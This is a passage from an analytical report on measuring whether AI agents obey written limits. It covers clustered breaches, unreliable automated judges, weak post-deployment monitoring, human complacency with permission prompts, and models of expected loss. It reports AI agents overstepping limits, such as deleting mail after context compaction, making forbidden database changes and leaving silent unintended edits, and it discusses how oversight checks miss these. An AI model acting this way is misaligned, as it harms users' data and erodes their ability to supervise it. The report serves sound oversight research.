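These bounds assume independent trials, but real results can vary more than independent trials would. Qu and colleagues tested MiniMax-M2.7 in Claude Code without the stated limits, using two random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a test). The breach rate was 21.1% with one seed and 6.6% with the other, a gap that independent trials would rarely produce. Results varied much less on their larger benchmark of 500 scenarios, where three seeds with GLM-4.6 gave rates between 11.4% and 12.8%.

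### Why an average can hide a rule that usually fails

Trials usually aren't independent, because an agent that breaks a rule in one situation is likely to break it again in the same situation. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they repeated some of their tasks.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found much stronger clustering. They gave each model 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times each. Software compared the final database with the correct one, so a run failed if the agent made a forbidden change or didn't finish the task.

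GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs, but that average describes few of the tasks. Over 20 runs of each task, it passed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time, and had mixed results on only 129. If every run had had a 58.3% chance of success, it would almost certainly not have passed any task all 20 times. These figures measure task success rather than adherence to instructions, but breaches may also be concentrated in particular tasks.

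Breaches clustered by situation in OverEager-Bench. In one repetition of the main benchmark, Claude Code overstepped in 12.4% of runs overall. It overstepped in 60% of the scenarios about exposing personal data, 45% of those about changing configurations, and none of the 25 about destroying data. With only 25 runs, though, the true rate for destroying data could plausibly be as high as about 12%.

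To see why clustering matters, suppose two companies each give an email agent to 100 employees, and each employee's inbox produces ten risky occasions a month. Both agents follow the deletion rule on 99% of occasions. At company A, the agent has a 1% chance of breaking the rule on each occasion. At company B, one employee has a very large inbox, and the agent always breaks the rule there and never elsewhere.

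| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches in a month | 10 | 10 |
| Employees affected | About 10 | 1 |
| Chance of finding a breach by checking 20 employees at random | 87% | 20% |
| Breach rate if ten employees had very large inboxes | 1% | 10% |

Company B's average predicts future compliance less reliably than Company A's, because it depends on how many large inboxes the agent handles. But Company B's problem is easier to fix once someone finds it, because the company can keep the agent out of large inboxes, whereas Company A has no particular situation to avoid.

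Clustering also changes what the 37% figure means. An employee at company A has a 37% chance of getting through 100 risky occasions without a breach. At company B, 99 of the 100 employees will get through all 100 occasions, and the other will have a breach on the first.

A test with clustered results provides less evidence than its number of runs suggests. Zhang and colleagues compared harmful and harmless tasks in 2,184 matched runs. When they treated every run as independent, the difference looked very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), but when they treated each of the 91 pairs of tasks as one observation, it could easily have been chance (p = 0.12). Someone calculating 3/N for a whole deployment should likewise base N on the number of different situations tested, because running one job 3,000 times provides strong evidence about that job but little about any other.

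### Measures that take repeated runs into account

Some researchers now report how often an agent succeeds on every attempt at a task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks five times and found that 24 passed at least once, but only 12 passed every time.

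A model can have a lower average success rate than another but pass more tasks on every attempt. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had an average success rate of 65.4%, compared with 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks on all 20 attempts, while GPT-5.4 passed only 128. Someone who needs a few known tasks done dependably might therefore prefer GPT-6 Astra.

An operator could test written rules the same way, by repeating each risky situation many times and listing those in which the agent ever breaks a rule. That list would be more useful than an average because it would show the operator where to add an enforced limit. But a situation with no breaches in 20 runs could still have a breach rate as high as about 14%.

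In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of reliability, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, introduced tool faults and changed the format of the data. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, even though the models became much better at the tasks.

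One measure, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is an agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. If applied to written rules, the measure would give a perfect score to an agent that always breaks a rule in certain situations and always follows it in others. Those breaches are still bad, but an operator can plan for them more easily than for occasional breaches that could happen anywhere.

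Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance as the share of tasks without a violation, and they score the severity of violations separately. The newest models they tested broke far fewer rules, and incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violations. They combine frequency and severity into a safety score:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

The safety score weights each violation by severity, with 0.25 for minor, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for serious. It is left out of the overall reliability average because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But the safety score can also hide rare, serious violations. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits serious violations in 1%. Operators therefore need to see frequency and severity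 separately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly states that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

The evidence on violations comes from only 26 customer service tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. A model with no violations on the 26 tasks could still have a violation rate of about 11% on similar tasks.

### What changes between a test and everyday use

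Sessions are often longer in use than in tests. Zhang and colleagues limited runs to five minutes and 35 turns, and one of their three harnesses did no compaction, so it couldn't lose a rule through compaction. In the staged inbox test by Wang and colleagues, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction but deleted mail in 30% of sessions afterwards. An operator who had tested only the shorter sessions would have calculated an upper bound of 3% on the deletion rate, a tenth of the rate after compaction.

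People also state limits less clearly than many tests do. Qu and colleagues argue that if a benchmark spells out what is allowed, an agent can match its actions to that text without inferring what the user wants, so they treat the 0.0% result as a sign that such tests are flawed. That result is still the more relevant one for an operator who writes limits that precisely. If an operator's staff type "clean up this folder", the 17.1% breach rate without stated limits is probably a better guide.

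If an operator tests one wording of a rule and deploys another, the measured compliance rate may not hold, even if both wordings mean the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning made many models less successful at tasks, whereas tool faults and changed data formats had little effect on most of them. They measured task success, though, and rule-following may not be equally sensitive to wording.

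An agent with new tools has new ways to break a rule. If it could only read mail during testing, the results aren't direct evidence of what it will send once it can write messages. When Rabanser and colleagues changed an agent's tools, they mostly gave existing functions different names and formats, so their reassuring result doesn't cover tools that let an agent do something new.

A change of model version can also make old test results unreliable. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists version changes among the reasons an application may start to fail after deployment, though the paper is an overview with little evidence of its own. An operator who switches versions should repeat the tests. An operator who switches harnesses should too, because the harness mattered a lot in OverEager-Bench.

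Higher stakes may have less effect on the breach rate, judging by Zhang and colleagues' comparison of harmful and harmless tasks. This gives some support for using harmless tests to estimate behaviour in more serious work, though all the harm in their study was simulated. Each breach still does more harm when the stakes are higher.

Zhang and colleagues' simulated user also had fixed intentions and always answered the agent's questions. They point out that real users may give inconsistent instructions, change their minds or be unavailable, and that how an agent frames a request may influence the user's answer.

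### Whether automated judges count breaches reliably

Large tests often use a language model to decide whether an agent followed a rule. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) examined whether such judges give the same answer when asked repeatedly. Four models wrote performance reviews and career statements from 80 invented employee profiles, under rules about length, format and tone. The same four models then judged all 320 texts, 90 times each.

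Across repeated judgments, a judge gave the same verdict on a given rule more than 99% of the time, but its stated reasons varied much more. For a rule limiting a review to 200 words, a judge's most common reason appeared in only about 19% of its judgments, mainly because its word count kept changing. It might count 185 words once and 192 the next time, and pass the text both times. When the judge only had to find a particular phrase or item in the text, its most common reason often appeared in more than 90% of judgments.

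A consistent verdict is therefore weak evidence that the judge has checked the rule properly. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary software for anything it can verify, such as length or format, and keeping language models for questions of meaning and tone. The study measured consistency, not correctness, and it used older models to judge short texts, so its percentages may not apply to current models that judge agents.

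Shergadwala also left out conditional rules, such as "if the employee is eligible, mention promotion". If the text doesn't mention promotion, a judge can't tell whether the writer broke the rule or correctly left promotion out, unless it knows whether the employee is eligible. Many rules for agents are also conditional. To check whether an agent followed "do not delete anything until I approve", a judge needs to see the deletion and everything the user said before it.

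Small errors by a judge matter more when breaches are rare. Suppose an agent commits a breach in 50 of 10,000 runs, and a judge detects 90% of breaches but wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. The judge will flag 45 real breaches and about 100 clean runs, so the measured breach rate will be about 1.45%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.5%. People can review the flagged runs to remove the false alarms, but this won't reveal the five breaches the judge missed.

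The AI judge used by Zhang and colleagues agreed with a person on 97 of 100 runs. That is accurate enough to measure a breach rate near 19%, but if the rate were below 1%, the judge's errors could outnumber the actual breaches. Human reviewers can also disagree with each other. When two people independently reviewed 50 runs for Qu and colleagues, one found 15 breaches and the other 19.

### What monitoring in use can and can't measure

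Operators can respond to these problems by measuring adherence after deployment. Monitoring covers their own tools, instructions and users, including long sessions and unusual requests that a test designer might not think of. It can also cover far more cases than a test.

Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (*Beyond Task Completion*, 2025) tested agents that manage cloud computing systems in a production environment at MontyCloud, a company that sells such software and employs two of the researchers. The agents completed their tasks but departed from expected policies or checks in ways that appeared only while they were running, and the existing assessment methods had missed this. The researchers therefore recommend recording what agents do during execution as well as checking the result.

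But monitoring counts only detected breaches. If an operator detects a share d of all breaches, the upper bound on the breach rate after N independent risky occasions with no known breach is about 3/(d × N). After 3,000 occasions, the bound is 0.1% if the operator detects every breach, but 0.5% if the operator detects only one in five. Operators rarely know d, and it probably varies with the kind of breach. The owner of a deleted file may soon look for it, but an agent could send a confidential file to the wrong person without anyone realising.

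Failed runs can also look successful. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent took an action meant to change something, the run ended normally, and the last tool response contained no explicit error. Someone watching only for crashes and error messages would have missed these failures. About 43% of all failed runs left an unintended extra change in the database. The researchers could detect these changes because they knew what the database should contain at the end, which an operator usually doesn't know.

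Public incident reports have the same weakness on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues caution that their 44 real cases may reflect which failures people document and share rather than how agents usually behave.

Operators can reduce the problem by thoroughly checking a random sample of sessions, whether or not anyone has complained. If reviewers would notice any breach, finding none in 300 sessions puts the upper bound on the share of sessions with a breach at about 1%. A random sample may still miss a rare situation in which the agent always fails, as at company B, so it makes sense to also check sessions that differ from the original tests, such as the longest ones and those involving a new tool.

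## How people supervise agents that usually comply

People approve nearly everything coding agents ask permission to do, and when Anthropic slipped a dangerous request in among routine ones, most people approved that too. Laboratory studies of older automation had suggested this would happen, because people check a system less when it rarely fails. Most of the new evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. A careful supervisor would also approve most requests from an agent that usually behaves, so a high approval rate could reflect either good judgement or inattention.

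### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment with an agent that asked for permission before it acted. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

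Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests. Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of all requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at that rate, then late in a session they refused dangerous commands hardly more often than harmless ones. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the dangerous command came at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw it early, for example by clicking through prompts faster.

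The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and approved the other 800. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, they refused only six (5%). Some commands were apparently harder for both testers and auto mode to recognise, so adding a person to the automated check would have helped less than the 13.6% figure suggests.

People may be more careful in their own work than the testers were. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and approving a destructive command can be reasonable in an environment that exists only for a test. In a survey of 107 software practitioners (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, *Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026), 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, and the commands were more obviously dangerous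 than many real breaches are.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The article doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how closely they resembled the ones auto mode was designed to catch. A check could also score well by blocking almost everything, but auto mode probably doesn't, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in an earlier test. These limits make the exact gap between people and the check uncertain, but they don't easily explain why 910 people approved a clearly dangerous command.

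Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It had earlier written that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured what typical testers did, not what a careful reviewer could do. But an operator who follows the advice has to make sure the reviewer is careful.

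### When overstepping is common

People caught far more in an experiment where the agent overstepped often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps.

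The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% fits the idea that people look harder when problems are common, but the studies differed in other ways. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, including any money or recipient involved. Some of their approvals may also not have been mistakes. Offering $12 travel insurance goes beyond the assistant's task, but the user might be happy to have it. Participants allowed 88% of unrequested calls to the airport but only 21% of public posts announcing that the user was travelling.

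The results from another of Yan's groups are harder to reconcile with that idea. A model approved eight harmless actions for these participants and sent them the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. They had reason to refuse most of the prompts they saw, but they blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the people who saw every action. Removing routine prompts saves effort, but it didn't make people more critical of the remaining prompts, at least in a session this short. This matters for tools like auto mode, which sometimes return a blocked action to the user for a decision.

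### What an approval rate can show

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts in an early count and 97% in the figure it published in August 2026. The company takes the higher figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex. But the approval rate depends mostly on how people handle harmless requests, because almost all requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous:

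| How the supervisor decides | Requests refused | Dangerous requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and refuses only dangerous requests | 10 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Reads everything and also refuses 290 harmless but unhelpful requests | 300 | 10 | 97% |
| Refuses 300 unhelpful requests and never notices danger | 300 | 0 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A supervisor who approves 97% of an agent's requests could be very good or useless. The most careful supervisor might have a higher approval rate than one who refuses requests for reasons unrelated to care.

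An automated reviewer can also approve almost everything, even though it doesn't get tired of prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Most of the agent's actions run inside a sandbox without any approval. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of the small fraction that need review.

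Anthropic also compares permission prompts with plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. They may read plans more closely, as Anthropic suggests, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, rather than because they noticed a danger.

Plans are also easier to judge than raw commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Someone could read that prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the second paper examined, and in 31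 of those 105 the prompt was uninformative.

When people describe their own habits, they sound more careful than Anthropic's testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. The researchers had interviewed 18 practitioners before the survey. One said that checking and approving each request by hand was exhausting, and that the agent had once done something different from what they thought they were approving. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

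### Permissions that remove the prompt

Approval rates also leave out actions that users allowed in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts Python. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so in practice this rule permits almost anything. The share of users with their own rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

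62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers that mode acceptable, but the figures don't separate them from sessions on people's ordinary computers.

A user who writes `Bash(python:*)` to stop prompts about running tests has usually decided only that tests can run without approval, but the rule also covers a program that the agent writes next month to delete old records. The user won't see a prompt for that program, so they will have no chance to notice that the situation has changed. Of the 105 cases that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links to user review, 80 involved actions that users had set to run automatically.

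More precise rules don't necessarily solve this. People in one of Yan's groups set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant was about to act. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. Yan had recruited some of this group separately to even out the numbers, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

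### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm the agent did, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

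These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each mode contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions might attract more harmless flags if, for example, people use the mode for longer or more ambitious work.

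People also chose which mode to use, and those who turned on auto mode before it was the default may have had better backups or safer projects. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, but this adds little evidence because a difference in flagging would also affect every level. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it's weaker evidence than the experiment, in which people and the check judged the same commands.

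### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), gives a more favourable picture of human supervision. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This would be calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand.

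The rise in automatic approval may partly explain the rise in interruptions. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but once they switch the prompts off, they can only interrupt it. The study counts interruptions but not refusals, so it doesn't show whether experienced users stop the agent more often overall. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more sceptically, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

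The reasons for interrupting don't show whether users catch broken rules either. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which could include stopping the agent from breaking a rule. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A user can interrupt often for these reasons and still miss an action that breaks a rule.

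Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that new users approve each action partly because the product requires it by default. It also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before releasing it. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since someone whose agent deleted a database early on may well have stopped using it.

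Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This too could be good supervision, because a better agent needs less correction. If calibrated trust can lead people to intervene either more or less, the amount of intervention is weak evidence of whether their trust is calibrated.

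There is better evidence that people pay more attention to riskier actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. One interviewee, who described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive, questions deletion requests, prefers to carry out justified ones personally, and keeps backups. Checking less is also reasonable for much of what agents do. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

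However, 33.6% of survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Interviewees mentioned growing familiarity and the number of prompts. They may have been adjusting to agents that had proved reliable, but we would then expect them to stay alert to clearly dangerous commands, and most of Anthropic's testers did not. The evidence better supports complacency as the explanation for how people handle prompts. Experienced users who have stopped relying on prompts do still step in, but the evidence doesn't show whether they do so when it matters.

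People's sense of control is a poor guide to how well they are supervising an agent. Yan's participants reported high control under all three arrangements, and their ratings didn't reliably differ, even though one group let through considerably more overreach.

### From observed success to untested tasks

Even an attentive person sees an agent handle only some situations and has to guess about the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such guesses. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

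For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, barely changed their expectations about arithmetic. But people did generalise between questions that seemed related, and a small language model could learn to predict how. A wrong answer was more likely to change their expectations than a right one.

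These generalisations can fail because a model's abilities don't follow human patterns. One model correctly tracked which positions players had swapped in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. A person who had seen the first answer would reasonably expect the second to be right too.

The researchers then tested whether people could form accurate expectations of eight models. They scored each expectation with this formula:

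score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimated probability of a correct answer, and α is the weight given to the model's wrong answers. Someone who gains 1 from a correct answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

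At the 50% threshold, GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, had the best score (0.569 after rescaling to a maximum of 1). At the 99% threshold it had the worst (0.379, against 0.392 for the best). It answered more questions correctly, but its successes also led people to expect too much of it, and these high expectations mattered more when errors did more harm. The difference at the high threshold is small, and Vafa and colleagues predicted people's beliefs from their survey instead of asking people about each model. All eight models are also very old by late 2026, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

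The study was about answering questions, but the same kind of inference applies to following rules. Someone who has seen an agent respect "do not delete anything" in one folder will probably expect it to do so in another. That would be a safe guess about a colleague, but an agent's compliance can depend on something the supervisor may never think about, as it apparently did on the size of Summer Yue's inbox.

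Breaches tend to cluster in particular situations, so a person's experience with an agent may predict its compliance very well on familiar tasks but badly on new ones. An experienced user may be right to stop checking routine work, but it is dangerous to extend that trust to a different kind of task, including through a standing permission.

### Normalization of deviance

Organisations can also learn the wrong lesson from success. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for a pattern in the history of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the pattern as departures from norms, such as safety protocols, becoming ingrained in an organisation.

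Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in Challenger's booster rockets, and hot gas had eroded the rings on earlier flights. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why engineers didn't treat this erosion as an emergency. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually the erosion became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted, and each safe return strengthened their belief that it was not a threat.

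NASA responded by waiving the requirements for the O-rings, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. In it, Vaughan says the agency "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". The shuttle had flown 24 times without being lost. Even if every flight had carried the same independent risk, that record would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after a similar history of foam breaking off and striking the vehicle.

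After an agent breaks a rule, a user may add a line to the instruction file and, if the next ten sessions go well, conclude that the new line worked. A breach in an unusually long session may look like a one-off. If an agent often edits a few files outside its task, the user may come to see those edits as normal and stop counting them as breaches.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI. He argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable and safe even though the models don't consistently follow instructions. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the essay in a December 2025 post, where he worries that nobody will act on prompt injection until an attack causes serious economic harm.

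In Vaughan's account of normalization of deviance, NASA's staff followed the rules, whereas Willison summarises the term as organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols or relaxing their standards. Following the rules convinced NASA's staff that they had done everything possible for safety. Senior reviewers relied on analysis from the engineers below them, so each review confirmed the earlier decision to keep flying. A company could make the same mistake with agents while following its own procedures. It might remove one approval step after three months with no reported problems, then use another three such months to justify removing the next, without checking whether anyone would have noticed a breach.

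People usually apply the concept after an accident, a weakness that critics also see in "complacency". Vaughan notes that every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, so accepting one was ordinary and didn't look like a warning at the time. Likewise, a developer who stops reading every prompt may be drifting towards an accident or may have correctly decided that the old standard was too strict, and the two look the same until something goes wrong.

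### How to tell calibration from luck

A long run without trouble is weak evidence that a user's trust in an agent is well judged. Suppose an agent commits a serious breach in one session in 1,000, independently of everything else. The chance that a user completes 750 sessions without a breach is 0.999⁷⁵⁰, or about 47%. Nearly half of users with that much experience would have a spotless record, whether they watched closely or not at all, and many would feel it justified their habits.

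Planting test requests in real work would provide much better evidence. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of a prompt, so a company could make the same change at random times in its employees' ordinary sessions, with their general consent. The share of planted requests that people refuse would measure their attention when their own projects are at stake. Comparing it with the share of ordinary requests they refuse would show whether they can tell planted requests from ordinary ones. This only works when people see prompts, so it can't cover sessions that start with prompts switched off.

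To find out how well people supervise by watching and interrupting, someone would need to search a random sample of sessions for breaches and count how many the user stopped in time. If experienced users stopped the breach before any harm in 80 of 100 sessions that had one, their higher rate of automatic approval would look justified. It wouldn't if they stopped only ten, even if they interrupted in 9% of turns. The February study measured interruptions but not missed breaches.

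It would also help to know whether people change how they check an agent when the agent changes. Developers often release new model versions, and some are worse than their predecessors at certain kinds of task. Users with calibrated trust should check those tasks more once they have had a chance to see the difference, and should always check irreversible actions more than reversible ones. If people approve actions in the same way whichever model they are using, they are probably following a routine rather than judging the agent.

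## When partial compliance is more dangerous than none

A rule that an agent usually follows can lead to more harm than no rule at all if people respond by checking the agent less or giving it more to do. Whether this happens depends partly on what partial compliance is compared with. One alternative is an agent that works in an inbox or a database with no effective rule about what to leave alone. Another is an agent that everyone knows ignores rules, so operators keep it away from anything it could damage, and it causes no loss but does no useful work.

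If OpenClaw had deleted mail from Summer Yue's toy inbox in the first week, she would have lost a few unimportant messages and probably never connected it to her real inbox. She connected it because it had behaved well. A mostly obedient agent was therefore more dangerous to her than an openly disobedient one would have been. It is less clear that the mostly obedient agent was more dangerous than one with the same access and no rule, because that depends on how much the rule changes people's behaviour.

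### A model of the expected loss

A simple formula gives the average loss an operator should expect:

expected loss = n × b × (1 − d) × h

Here n is the number of risky occasions, b is the share of them on which the agent commits a breach, d is the catch rate, and h is the average harm from a breach that nobody stops. For an agent with no dangerous access, n is zero.

A written rule lowers b. But a supervisor who rarely sees a breach may check less, which lowers d. An operator who trusts the agent may also give it more tasks, which raises n, or connect it to more valuable things, which raises h.

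The table works through two illustrations. In both, a rule cuts the breach rate from 20% to 2%.

| | Breach rate | Catch rate | Uncaught breaches per risky occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive supervisor, no rule | 20% | 97% | 0.6% |
| Same supervisor, relaxed by the rule | 2% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Inattentive supervisor, no rule | 20% | 17% | 16.6% |
| Same supervisor, relaxed by the rule | 2% | 5% | 1.9% |

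The 97% is roughly the share of failures that people detected in the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) when monitoring was their only task. The other catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. Nobody has observed the same group fall from 97% to 13.6%, and the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% as the number of prompts rose, not after a new rule was introduced. The cases are examples of what could happen and don't establish what usually happens.

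For the attentive supervisor, the rule prevents nine in ten breaches but nearly triples the number that go uncaught. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the rule helps this supervisor only if it brings the breach rate below about 0.7%. At a breach rate of 2%, it helps only if the supervisor keeps catching more than 70% of breaches. For the inattentive supervisor, the same rule removes almost nine tenths of the uncaught breaches.

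In general, writing 0 for the situation without the rule and 1 for the situation with it, the rule increases the expected loss when

b₀/b₁ < (n₁/n₀) × (1 − d₁)/(1 − d₀) × (h₁/h₀)

The left side is how many times rarer breaches become. The right side is the growth in the number of risky occasions, times the growth in the share of breaches missed, times the growth in the harm each one does. If access stays the same, breaches become 10 times rarer in both illustrations, while the share missed grows by a factor of 29 for the attentive supervisor and 1.1 for the inattentive one.

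Inattention alone can do only limited damage, because at worst the supervisor misses every breach. If a rule makes breaches k times rarer and the agent's access doesn't change, the rule can increase the loss only if the supervisor was previously catching more than 1 − 1/k of breaches. If breaches become ten times rarer, for example, the supervisor must have been catching more than 90% of them for the loss to increase.

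The less a rule reduces breaches, the more easily a supervisor's reduced attention can outweigh its benefit. In the paired jobs that Qu and colleagues ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, stating the limit made breaches about four times rarer, so the supervisor would have to start out catching more than 75% of breaches before relaxing could outweigh that benefit. In their broader set of scenarios, GLM-4.6 broke explicit limits only about 1.2 times less often than unstated ones, which lowers the threshold to about 18%. A supervisor who relaxes after reading a clear rule may therefore be checking much less closely even though the rule prevents few breaches.

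Growing access has no such ceiling. The inattentive supervisor in the illustration would be worse off than before if the operator responded to the rule by giving the agent ten times as many risky occasions. The operator would presumably also get more work done, so accepting a larger total loss isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Why danger can peak at intermediate adherence

So far the catch rate has been a number chosen for each case. Suppose instead that it depends on how well the agent behaves. A supervisor checks an action only if the agent has broken the rule at least once in the last nine risky occasions, and checking always catches a breach. If the agent's adherence rate is c and occasions are independent, the chance that the last nine were all clean is c⁹. A breach then goes uncaught with probability c⁹, and the share of occasions that end in an uncaught breach is (1 − c) × c⁹:

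| Adherence rate | Uncaught breaches per risky occasion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

The agent that obeys its instructions 90% of the time leaves about 40 times as many uncaught breaches as the one that obeys half the time. Making the agent more obedient increases the number of uncaught breaches until it reaches 90%, after which any further improvement reduces them.

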